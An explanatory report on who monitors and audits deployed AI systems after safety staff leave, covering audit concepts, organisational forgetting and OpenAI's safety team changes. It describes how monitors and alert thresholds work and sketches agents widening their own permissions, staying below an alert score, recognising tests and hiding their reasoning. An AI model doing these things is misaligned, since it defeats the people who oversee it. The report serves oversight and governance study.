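# Who audits and monitors deployed AI systems after safety staff leave

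## Who monitors and who audits an AI system in use

AI companies monitor their systems after release. Software scans what a system does and flags anything that looks harmful, staff interpret the flags, and other people inside or outside the company occasionally check whether this arrangement works. Fairly few specialists know how these systems fail and what the monitors miss. Many of them left the leading companies between 2024 and 2026, and several safety teams broke up, which raises the question of who does this work now and how well.

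Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) edits a file that sets its own permissions. A monitor flags the session and adds an alert to a queue. The engineer who read that queue until she left last month knew that most alerts of this kind came from a harmless quirk in the company's software, and she could pick out the few that did not. Somebody now has to decide whether to stop the agent, but the company may never have settled who. If nobody decides, the unanswered alert will go unnoticed unless another person has the job of checking that alerts get answered.

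### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and assurance

Responding to alerts is part of monitoring, and an audit checks whether anyone is doing it. Even specialists are unsure where monitoring ends and auditing begins. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant at a US government workshop who asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

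A real agent helps to keep the terms apart. OpenAI's staff use coding agents inside the company, and IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 how the company watches them. A system built on one of OpenAI's own models goes through each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading both the agent's use of tools and its internal reasoning. It gives suspicious cases a category and a severity and passes them to people for review. This is monitoring: continuous observation of a system in use, so that somebody can notice harmful behaviour and stop it. (A review that starts after the session has ended comes too late for that session, of course. It can only stop the next one.)

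An evaluation would test the same agent at a chosen moment. Before a new version goes to staff, testers might put it in a closed-off copy of the working environment, give it an opportunity to disable a safeguard, and count how often it does so. An audit would examine both the agent and the people and procedures around it. The auditor might draw fifty severe alerts from the past quarter and check whether a person dealt with each one within the time set by the company's written rule. Assurance is the resulting statement to the board, a regulator or the public, backed by evidence, that the control is effective.

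In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit roughly as a qualified party's examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims, using evidence to establish whether its statements are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. They warn against abstraction error, their term for testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. A company can run excellent evaluations of a model and still have nobody reviewing its alerts. They also sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, where they place the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information that the company supplies. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception.

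Brundage and colleagues also say that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They want new reviews after events such as a major training run, a new release or a serious incident. Their list doesn't include a wave of resignations, but it probably should, since a finding that "staff review all severe alerts" may depend on two or three people.

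### Systems that never leave the company

OpenAI's internal coding agents have no outside customers, but they count as deployed under two definitions. Brundage and colleagues consider a system deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by its own staff or anyone else. Rao and colleagues require the system to be in at least partial working operation, but do not require a public release.

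There are good reasons to distinguish internal systems from public ones. According to IT Brief UK, an internal coding agent can reach some company systems, read the documentation and code behind the safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter them. A chatbot on a public website rarely has such opportunities. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may also keep certain systems in-house because they are dangerous. Tests of the public products then reveal little about those systems. Internal systems also have no customers to complain about them or independent researchers to probe them for faults. The staff who read the alerts may be the only people who can see a failure, so their departure matters more here than it would for a public product.

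### The three lines model

Many industries, including banking and aviation, use the three lines model to divide the work of managing and checking risk. The current version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), a professional body that revised the older "three lines of defense" and updated the text in September 2024. The first line makes and supplies a product and owns its risks. The second line consists of risk specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the organisation that answers to the board, stays out of management's decisions and checks the work of the other two lines. The board oversees all three, and outside providers can add further assurance. The IIA stresses that the lines work at the same time, not in numbered order. One team may combine operating and risk duties.

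*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would manage risks in an AI company. Research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks, reporting up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. They have the closest view of the system because they know how they built it and can watch what it does each day. But they lack distance from their own work. Critics of the three lines of defense model, cited by Schuett, found that people in these roles historically had incentives to choose profit over caution when the two conflicted.

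In Schuett's scheme, the risk specialists are the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. Safety teams hold much of the technical knowledge, but in 2022 Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and governance teams rarely thought of risk management as their responsibility. On the whole, he advised companies against giving them second-line duties. Where that is still the case, a company can dissolve a safety team and lose its knowledge without leaving any formal risk post vacant.

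Safety and risk staff can see test results, alerts and whatever the product teams bring them. They may not realise that they see only what those teams choose to show, a problem Schuett takes from research on banks. The IIA holds that, because these staff are part of management, they are never fully independent of it, even when their head reports directly to the board.

Internal auditors should have free access to people, data and resources, but they will still miss problems that they lack the expertise to recognise. An auditor can confirm that somebody closed an alert without knowing whether closing it was right. Moving a safety engineer into the audit unit helps only in part, because internal auditors must not give assurance on work they were recently responsible for, so the engineer could not audit the monitor she used to run. Schuett found that in 2022 the big technology companies had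 internal audit units that often neglected AI's risks to society, while research laboratories the size of OpenAI and DeepMind at the time usually had no such unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how one might work.

The board has the most authority but sees the least of the AI system directly. The IIA's explanatory guide *The Three Lines Model* observes that board members often meet only a few times a year and have other jobs. They therefore depend on management's reports and need someone independent to confirm them. A board would learn of an unanswered alert only if an executive chose to mention it or an auditor came across it.

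The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, this result concerns perceptions, and the companies were quite unlike an AI laboratory.

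Critics also object that several layers of control create a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others. Schuett answers that clearly assigning duties reveals gaps, including those where two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. The unread alert queue is one such gap, and he seems right that assigning it an owner in writing would help. He concedes that structure alone is not enough and that a company also needs able and willing people, which is a major limitation for a company that has just lost them.

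### What outsiders can see

Outside evaluators do not report to the company's management, but their access is limited. Most can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its inner workings. According to Brundage and colleagues, contracts are negotiated individually, and the developer has substantial influence over when an assessment of non-public material happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Schuett adds that external auditors may lack context and that their findings usually reflect a single point in time. Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome these limits by working inside a company with standing access to its systems and staff.

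Other information lies scattered among the firms and people that use a model. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, drew a map of it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They distinguish hosts (the cloud companies or developers that make a model available), application providers who build products on it, the users of those products, and the people whom its use affects, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI system has screened. These groups hold different pieces of three kinds of information:

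| Kind of information | What it covers | Why it is hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Which businesses use which model, in what sector and country | Competition and privacy concerns make hosts reluctant to disclose it |
| Application usage | What people do with a product, including misuse and malfunctions | Tracking it can mean reading private conversations |
| Impact and incidents | Harm, near misses and wider effects on society | Reporting was voluntary, and research into effects was thin |

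As of June 2024, regulators generally had no power to demand usage data. Competition authorities could ask which businesses had built on a model, but mostly when reviewing a merger. The companies' own information was also incomplete. Stein and Dunlop distinguish information a firm already has from information it must make an effort to gather, and they found that most firms lacked the second kind.

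A business that builds on another company's model knows its own customers and sees its product's failures directly, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or on what data. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report complained of having to keep pace with vendors' rapid releases while checking each new feature against their own policies. The developer, in turn, may not know how people use its model unless the business tells it. When a system never leaves its developer, the host, provider and user are the same company, and outsiders have no information about the system unless that company shares it.

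Companies tend to make their disclosures in a few standard documents. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's properties and risks. A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the risks its models pose and the measures against them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety framework contains a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Developers usually write all of these themselves, and Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

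### Whose job it is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who work with deployed systems about responsibility. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for its AI consortium (157). The resulting paper, NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al.), was published in March 2026. It gives total attendance as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed published work, starting with 23 papers and expanding to 87, and two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. This method can show what practitioners regard as unsettled, but not how many companies have an alert queue that nobody is responsible for.

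The paper's section "Responsibility – Who Monitors?" lists participants' questions without answering them. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, who must put things right after an incident, and who can act on what monitoring finds. They also asked how to avoid making end users check a system's output, and how to replace one-off outside evaluations with something lasting. Elsewhere in the paper, a participant says it is unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly.

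In a separate passage on resources, participants described difficulty both in hiring experts and in training existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough qualified staff risks "blind spots and overconfidence" in its monitoring. Overconfidence is perhaps the worse of the two, since a team that cannot interpret its alerts may wrongly conclude from a quiet month that the system is safe. Four of the paper's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

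As a partial remedy, Stein and Dunlop propose that each large AI company make a senior staff member, with a dedicated support team, accountable for risk procedures after deployment and for passing on what those procedures reveal. That would settle who has to respond to an alert. Whether that person can tell a harmless alert from a dangerous one depends on the company's institutional memory, meaning the knowledge from past experience that it can still retrieve and use when staff change.

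## What knowledge leaves with safety staff, and what written records keep

When an engineer who reads a monitor's alerts leaves, the monitor, its code and a log of every alert remain. Her successor has access to all of these from the first day but may still not know whether the next alert is harmless.

Some of what she knew was already in a file, and she could have written down much more in a day or two if anyone had asked. The rest was tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has never put into words and perhaps can't. The table below sorts what a successor needs into these three groups. The division is approximate, since some companies keep much better notes than others.

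| What the successor needs to know | Written, writable or tacit | What he is likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| Why the alert threshold is where it is | Writable | The number is in the code, but the reason may be in an old chat thread or nowhere |
| Which alerts are usually false | Partly writable, partly tacit | A list of common causes, at best |
| Which tests a model has learned to recognise | Writable | The test results, without the doubts about them |
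| Which exceptions the company granted, and why | Exception written, reason writable | A setting that lets one team's agents do what others may not |
| Whom to call | Name written, the rest tacit | A contact list that doesn't show who answers at night or who can really stop an agent |

The row on tests concerns models that behave better when they detect a test than they would in real work. A specialist who suspects this will give less weight to a good result. The result goes on file, but she may mention her suspicion only to a colleague, and a successor who reads only the file will then trust the test more than she did.

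Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose the company once allowed a research team's agents to edit configuration files for an experiment, and the permission is still in the settings a year later. If nobody recorded the reason, the successor can't tell whether the permission should have ended with the experiment, and removing it may break something people now depend on.

A few sentences written at the right time would close both of these gaps. Knowing how to recognise a false alert is harder to write down. An engineer who dismisses one in two seconds may be responding to the name of a tool or the order of a few commands without noticing. If her manager asks for a list of false-alarm causes, she will give the obvious ones. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on how organisations learn, quotes the management consultant Dave Snowden as saying, "We always know more than we can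 say." Nuclear operators try to find such gaps in advance by scoring how much knowledge they would lose with each departure, and some banking rules require a written handover.

### Where an organisation keeps its memory

A company's staff hold only part of its memory. The management scholars Walsh and Ungson (1991) gave what has become the standard account of where the rest is kept. As Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarises it, an organisation adds to its memory each time it makes a decision and evaluates the consequences. This information is spread across several places rather than held in a central archive, and it affects a present decision only if somebody retrieves it.

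Walsh and Ungson named five places inside an organisation that hold its knowledge: individuals, culture, transformations, structure and ecology. For the alert queue, the individual is the engineer who remembers a bad week of false alarms. Culture covers shared language and habits, such as a team's nickname for a certain harmless alert, which a newcomer would not understand. Transformations are procedures and formal systems, including the monitor's code and the rule for reviewing what it flags. Structure is the division of roles, so a post with a duty to answer alerts preserves the knowledge that somebody once thought the duty necessary. Ecology is the physical workplace. If the people who read the alerts sit beside the people who build the agents, they can get an answer in a minute. After an office move, they may wait a day or not ask at all.

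A single resignation mostly affects the first of these. A company that dissolves a whole team can also lose the nickname, the post and the seating plan. Splitting up a team of six therefore probably does more damage than six resignations spread over several years, with a replacement trained each time. In discussing layoffs, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* argues that some expertise lies in the relationships between people, tools and tasks, and is lost when one of the people leaves, even if everyone else stays.

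The 1991 list has no separate category for a company's own computer databases, where an AI company keeps most of its records. Databases make records easy to keep but do much less to make them easy to find, because a successor has to know that a discussion took place before searching for it, and may not know the words its participants used.

Software can also preserve knowledge, but some kinds do so better than others. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that traditional rule-based technology slows the loss of organisational knowledge because it stores that knowledge in a stable form, whereas machine-learning systems bring new risks because their predictions depend on historical training data. AI companies use both kinds to monitor their agents. Safety staff can still read a rule such as "alert whenever an agent edits its own permissions" after its author has left. A monitor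 built on a language model can catch behaviour that no rule covers, but a successor can't inspect it in the same way, and it may rely on examples from older agents that behaved differently from the current ones.

### How fast an organisation forgets

Researchers have mostly studied forgetting in factories and shipyards, where output is easy to count. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, set out the usual model, which goes back to work by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple in 1990. With K for knowledge, it is:

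K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge in period t, and K(t−1) is the stock one period earlier. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one period to the next, so 1 − λ is the rate of forgetting. q(t) is the new experience gained during the period. Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers count ships built or emergencies attended and estimate which value of λ best explains current performance.

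An organisation keeps a fraction λ of its knowledge from one month to the next. If λ is 1, it loses none. If λ is 0.8, an organisation with 100 units of knowledge keeps 80 and has to gain 20 each month to stay level. If λ is 0.95, it has to gain only five.

The best-known estimates of knowledge loss come from the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a simple cargo vessel, during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* takes its figures for the yards from *The Infinite Alphabet*, a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. According to Hidalgo, Argote and her colleagues estimated that the yards lost about 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later controlled for other factors and estimated 3% to 6%.

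The gap looks modest until it compounds. Suppose a yard with 100 units stops building ships, so that q(t) is zero. At a monthly loss of 15% it has 85 units after one month and about 72 after two. After a year the two sets of estimates describe very different organisations:

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Units left after 12 months, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | 15% to 25% | 14 to 3 |
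| Thompson | 3% to 6% | 69 to 48 |

Even the lower range may be too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources from the US National Archives and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". These records let him control for changes in what the yards were building. Without that control, a yard that switched to a more complicated ship would look less productive even if its workers had forgotten nothing.

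The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?* describes a similar correction in aircraft production. Economists studying two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011, found that forgetting played a much smaller role once they included factors that earlier work had left out. For the L-1011, shortages of labour and parts explained some of what had looked like lost knowledge. High forgetting rates are therefore suspect unless the researchers have ruled out such explanations.

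The shipyard studies are also weak evidence on staff turnover. Argote and her colleagues did not establish that turnover lowered productivity, and David and Brachet describe the evidence as mixed even after Thompson re-examined the question. They think the data were partly to blame, because earlier researchers knew how many workers joined and left but not which ones. Two firms can have the same turnover rate even if one has lost its most experienced person and the other a recent recruit. Headcount is a poor measure of the state of an AI safety team for the same reason.

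David and Brachet avoided this problem by studying ambulance crews. They reconstructed individual paramedics' experience from records of about 613,000 trauma call-outs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, and measured performance from 2001 onwards by the total time taken to get a patient to hospital. Ambulance companies send whichever crew is near and available, so veterans can't choose the easy cases. When the researchers checked this, they found that a paramedic's experience was unrelated to most characteristics of the patient and the scene.

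In David and Brachet's study of paramedics, about 70% of a company's experience carried over from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 24% after a year. Each quarter, the company kept about 77% of the past experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37% of the experience of those who left. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover, assuming that a complete beginner replaces the average paramedic.

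If a paramedic with experience worth 200 call-outs stays with the company but attends no emergencies for three months, the company still has the equivalent of 154. If she leaves, it has 74. After a year at the same rates, it would have about 71 if she stayed and 4 if she left. The estimate for leavers is less precise, but even at the top of its margin of error, the company would keep only about 14 after a year. The loss came from the older experience that left with departing paramedics. New paramedics didn't seem to cause it, because as far as David and Brachet could tell, a newcomer's recent call-outs were worth as much to the company as a veteran's.

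Ambulance work may exaggerate how quickly skills fade in people who stay. David and Brachet cite research showing that speed declines more readily than accuracy and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. A safety analyst deciding whether an agent is hiding something relies more on accuracy and follows fewer fixed steps. There is also some evidence from federal IT projects, which are much more like AI monitoring systems than ships are. *Organizational Memory Loss*, an essay on how companies forget, cites a 2025 study of these projects across 94 US agencies, which found that employee turnover significantly disrupted outcomes.

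None of these studies measured AI safety work. They concern production, emergency care and government IT, so applying them to a safety team is an inference. Serious incidents are rare, so a safety team gains little new experience to replace what it loses. But David and Brachet argue that departures do less harm when technology changes, because new technology makes old experience less valuable anyway. Knowing how last year's model tried to get round a safeguard may be nearly worthless this year, but the reason the company granted an exception is usually worth knowing for as long as the exception lasts.

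Probably the most worrying difference is that a monitoring team that has forgotten what to look for may just find fewer problems, whereas a shipyard that has forgotten how to build ships can see that each ship is taking longer. It seems reasonable to conclude from the ambulance study that departures can do more harm than the fading of skills among those who remain, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to AI monitoring teams.

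### What each kind of record preserves

David and Brachet expect poor records to make both kinds of forgetting worse, since people who stay have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers have no body of knowledge to learn from. They did not measure this effect. *Organizational forgetting Part II*, a 2020 review, lists what prevents knowledge loss as an open problem, with contradictory explanations based on either written codification and technology or social networks.

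A successor at an AI company relies heavily on whichever records they inherit, most of which were made for purposes other than helping a successor.

| Record | What a successor can reconstruct | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The tests before release and their published results | Later changes, unpublished results, the settings of internal monitors |
| Risk report | The company's view of its risks on a given date, and the safeguards it relied on | Disagreements behind that view, and how staff ran the safeguards from day to day |
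| Safety case | How the evidence was meant to support a claim of safety, and on what assumptions | Arguments the team abandoned, and whether the assumptions still hold |
| Incident log | What went wrong, when, and how staff responded | Failures nobody noticed, and false alarms closed without comment |
| Evaluation code | Exactly how a test runs and how it is scored | Why the team chose these scenarios, and whether a model recognises them |
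| Decision record | The choice, who made it, the alternatives and the reason | Choices that nobody thought worth recording, and the skill needed to apply them |

System cards and risk reports are the easiest records to find, because companies publish many of them, but they are the least useful for running a monitor. They describe a system at one moment, for outside readers. Companies also have good reasons to leave out operational detail, such as the exact score at which a monitor raises an alert, since a person or model that knew the score could try to stay just below it.

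A company's safety framework has a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. A new employee needs a record of individual decisions to find out which internal models fell under the framework and why others did not. OpenAI also expects to keep revising the framework, so that record should note which version was in force at the time.

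#### Safety cases

Safety cases come closer to what a successor needs because they contain reasons. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. A safety case for an internal coding agent might claim that the agent can't disable its own safeguards unnoticed. It would support that claim with evidence, perhaps a test in which the monitor flagged 95 of 100 staged attempts, and with an assumption that staff review every severe alert.

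A successor who reads this learns why the monitor's sensitivity matters. If someone has since raised the alert threshold, the figure of 95 no longer applies, and the successor can see which claim is now in doubt. A system card might include the same figure without the claim that depends on it.

Like an audit finding, a safety case can go out of date when the reviewers it relies on resign. A polished safety case can also omit how uncertain its authors were. They may have tried three arguments and kept the one that survived. A successor could learn a lot about the system's weak points from the two that failed, so they would be worth keeping in an appendix.

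A safety case would be most useful when a company requires evidence before work goes ahead, as companies sometimes do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold while it ran smaller experiments, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that the model was aligned (would behave as intended). OpenAI also kept a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models paused until it could move them to environments that met a stricter security standard.

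Of the two conditions, the security standard is easier for new staff to apply because it can be written as a checklist. "More evidence of alignment" requires someone to judge how much is enough. If the people who set that condition leave before the run resumes, their successors will have no set threshold to apply. A safety case written before the run would have to explain how the evidence supports a specific claim, so a later reader could dispute the reasoning.

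#### Incident logs and evaluation code

Incident logs are most valuable when a company turns them into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example involving a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, then built new evaluations from those failures. OpenAI reasoned that a useful evaluation should resemble real use in both the mix and length of tasks, and found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in service.

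OpenAI also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, after which the user decides whether the alarm was false. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had earlier taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity.

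Replaying incidents preserves knowledge that would otherwise depend on someone's memory, and an employee who joined last week can run the same test. A written summary isn't enough for this, because the company must have kept enough of the original environment to recreate it. Replays also cover only failures that somebody noticed, and OpenAI's sample was small. Knowledge can be lost, too, when severity ratings are kept without the reasoning behind them. A successor who has only the rating "low" can't tell whether it would still be low for an agent with wider permissions.

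Unlike a summary, evaluation code on its own gives every detail of the procedure but almost nothing about its purpose. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells a story from the textile industry that shows a similar problem. Moses Brown, a New England businessman, had acquired a spinning machine modelled on the English system but couldn't get it to work properly until Samuel Slater, who had operated such machines in England, arrived and fixed it. Like Brown's machine, a test for a language model can have faults that only an experienced operator could recognise. It may run without errors and return a reassuring score, even though the person who wrote it knows that the newest models recognise the third scenario as a test.

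#### Decision records

A decision record is a short, dated note of a choice and the reasons for it. It takes little time to write and is often the most useful record for a successor. An episode at OpenAI shows the kind of knowledge such a record can preserve. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. If training rewards a model for how that text looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is going to do. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade this text during reinforcement learning, but found that it had accidentally done so with some recent models.

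OpenAI published its analysis, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, assessed it from outside in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, which had found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful to monitors but had not ruled out effects that are harder to measure. Somebody who takes over a monitor two years later can learn from these documents that the problem occurred, why it mattered and how much confidence the evidence deserved. If he later finds that one model's reasoning looks suspiciously tidy, he can use them to begin investigating.

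No company will publish an analysis, with an outside review, each time an engineer changes a number in a settings file. Staff may also be reluctant to put frank doubts in writing if they think a court or a journalist could read them. As a result, the small decisions that a successor deals with every day often have the thinnest records.

### A handover with and without the reason

Suppose the monitor from the alert queue gives each agent session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 60. In March, an update to one of the company's software tools causes agents to rewrite their permissions file every time they start. This is harmless, but the monitor scores it at about 70, and the queue fills with false alarms. The engineer raises the threshold to 80 so she can find the serious cases again. She intends to lower it once the tools team fixes the update. She leaves in April, the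 fix arrives in May, and her successor starts in June.

The successor finds an alert threshold of 80 and few alerts in the queue. The code history has a comment from March that reads "raise threshold, too noisy". He can work out that there used to be too many alerts, but he doesn't know what caused them or whether the cause has gone. He leaves the threshold at 80, which feels cautious because his predecessor was an expert and presumably had her reasons. When an agent tries to widen its own permissions in July and scores 72, no alert appears.

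He could try lowering the threshold to 60. This would work, because the tools team has fixed the update, but he can't know that beforehand. If he were wrong, he would be overwhelmed by false alarms in his first month. A more careful approach would be to review the stored sessions from March onwards that scored between 60 and 80. That could take days, assuming the company has kept them, and he would have to judge each session without the experience that made his predecessor quick at it.

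Now suppose she had spent ten minutes writing a note. She would have recorded the date, the old and new thresholds, the faulty update and the scores it produced, along with the name of the manager who approved the change and a contact in the tools team. She would also have written that sessions scoring between 60 and 80 were going unreviewed, and that the threshold should return to 60 once the update was fixed.

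With this information, he can call the tools team on his first day and learn that the fix went out in May. He replays some known incidents at the old threshold, much as OpenAI did with its new monitor, and checks that the false alarms have stopped. Then he lowers the threshold and looks through the sessions that nobody reviewed in the meantime. At the lower threshold, the July attempt produces an alert.

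The note also lets him disagree with her. She could have silenced only the alerts from the faulty update and left the threshold at 60 for everything else, which would have dealt with the noise at much less risk. An auditor or a colleague reading the note in March might have pointed this out, but couldn't have done so from the threshold number alone.

He still has to learn to tell a harmless alert from a dangerous one, and he can't learn that from the note. The company could have helped by hiring him before she left. The two of them could have judged fifty old alerts separately and discussed their disagreements, which would have revealed some of the cues she used without noticing. Similarly, builders in Japan reconstruct the Ise Shrine every 20 years, partly so that one generation can pass its techniques on to the next.

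If an overlap is impossible, she can at least leave the fifty alerts, with her verdict on each and a line explaining it. The alerts will become less useful as the agents change, so somebody has to keep adding new ones. She should also schedule a reminder to the team's shared inbox to review the threshold at the end of May, because a reminder in her own calendar would be lost when the company closed her account.

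## Who took over safety duties after departures at AI companies

OpenAI closed three of its safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The Financial Times reported that it disbanded a fourth, Preparedness, in July 2026, but the company denies this. Journalists covering these changes usually name the department that took over the work, and occasionally the person.

Judging by outside descriptions, the four teams did research, advised executives and tested models for dangerous abilities. Reading alerts was not the main job of any of them. Closing one wouldn't by itself leave alerts unread, but it would disperse people who knew what a monitor should look for, and some of the few who could tell an executive that a model was too dangerous to use.

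| OpenAI team | Duty | Ended | Who took over | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems more capable than people | May 2024 | The wider research organisation | Who became responsible for which project |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for much more powerful AI, and economic research | October 2024 | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams | Who now gives that advice to executives and the board |
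| Mission Alignment | Some of AGI Readiness's projects, among other work | February 2026 | Nobody named in the coverage | What happened to those projects |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks, and plans to contain them | July 2026 (disputed) | Separate leads for cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Who combines their findings |

### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

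OpenAI had given its Superalignment team under four years to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. The team's two leads, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left within days of each other. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research.

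Some of the people who might have carried on the work soon left too. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and its alignment lead, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left. According to WIRED, Mia Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026. These accounts don't cover who led the work in the two years between, or which of Superalignment's projects survived.

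The handover of OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team is better documented because its leader, Miles Brundage, described it himself. Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, resigned after six years at the company. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, includes his full farewell message. The economic research team was to join Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building, and the remaining staff would join other teams. Brundage worked with Achiam on the transfer before leaving, so he probably passed some of his knowledge to Achiam directly.

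Colleagues told Brundage they were sad to see him leave because he had been willing to raise concerns, a role that was probably not in his job description. He replied that they all had an obligation to speak up. That's good advice, but when everyone shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to someone else. He had also advised the executives and the board, and he named nobody in his message to continue that work.

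Sixteen months later, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment and made Achiam its chief futurist. Any AGI Readiness projects still running at that point needed a new team for the second time. Gizmodo guessed that Mission Alignment had been the successor to Superalignment, but Brundage's message shows that it took on some of his own team's work. If reporters have to guess what a team was for, outsiders can hardly check whether anyone took over its duties.

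### The heads of Preparedness

Preparedness had the most formal duties of the four teams. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its most capable models. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), Safety Systems originally looked after existing products such as ChatGPT, Superalignment dealt with superintelligent models, and Preparedness identified the risks of new frontier models and passed its findings to both.

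The team tested for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. The team sent its reports to an internal advisory group and the company's leadership, and the board could veto the decision.

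At least three people have led the team.

| Head of Preparedness | Period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Until July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Candela became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| No head named in the coverage | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic |
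| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | He moved to work on AI that improves itself |

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports the first two changes. OpenAI announced neither at the time, and Candela's became public only when he posted about it on LinkedIn three weeks later. A spokesperson then said that several teams shared the preparedness work, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI had therefore distributed this work in 2025 before hiring a new head in February 2026. On either account of what happened that July, it had by then divided the work by subject again.

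With these changes, the team also lost people who had shaped its main document, OpenAI's safety framework, known as the Preparedness Framework. Candela worked closely on the second version, which OpenAI published the day after he announced his move. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Mądry and Candela had already moved to other work, and David Robinson, who had helped draft the framework, resigned that autumn.

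### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report, as did many other outlets. OpenAI then sent a denial to at least two of them, The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. According to the statement, OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety".

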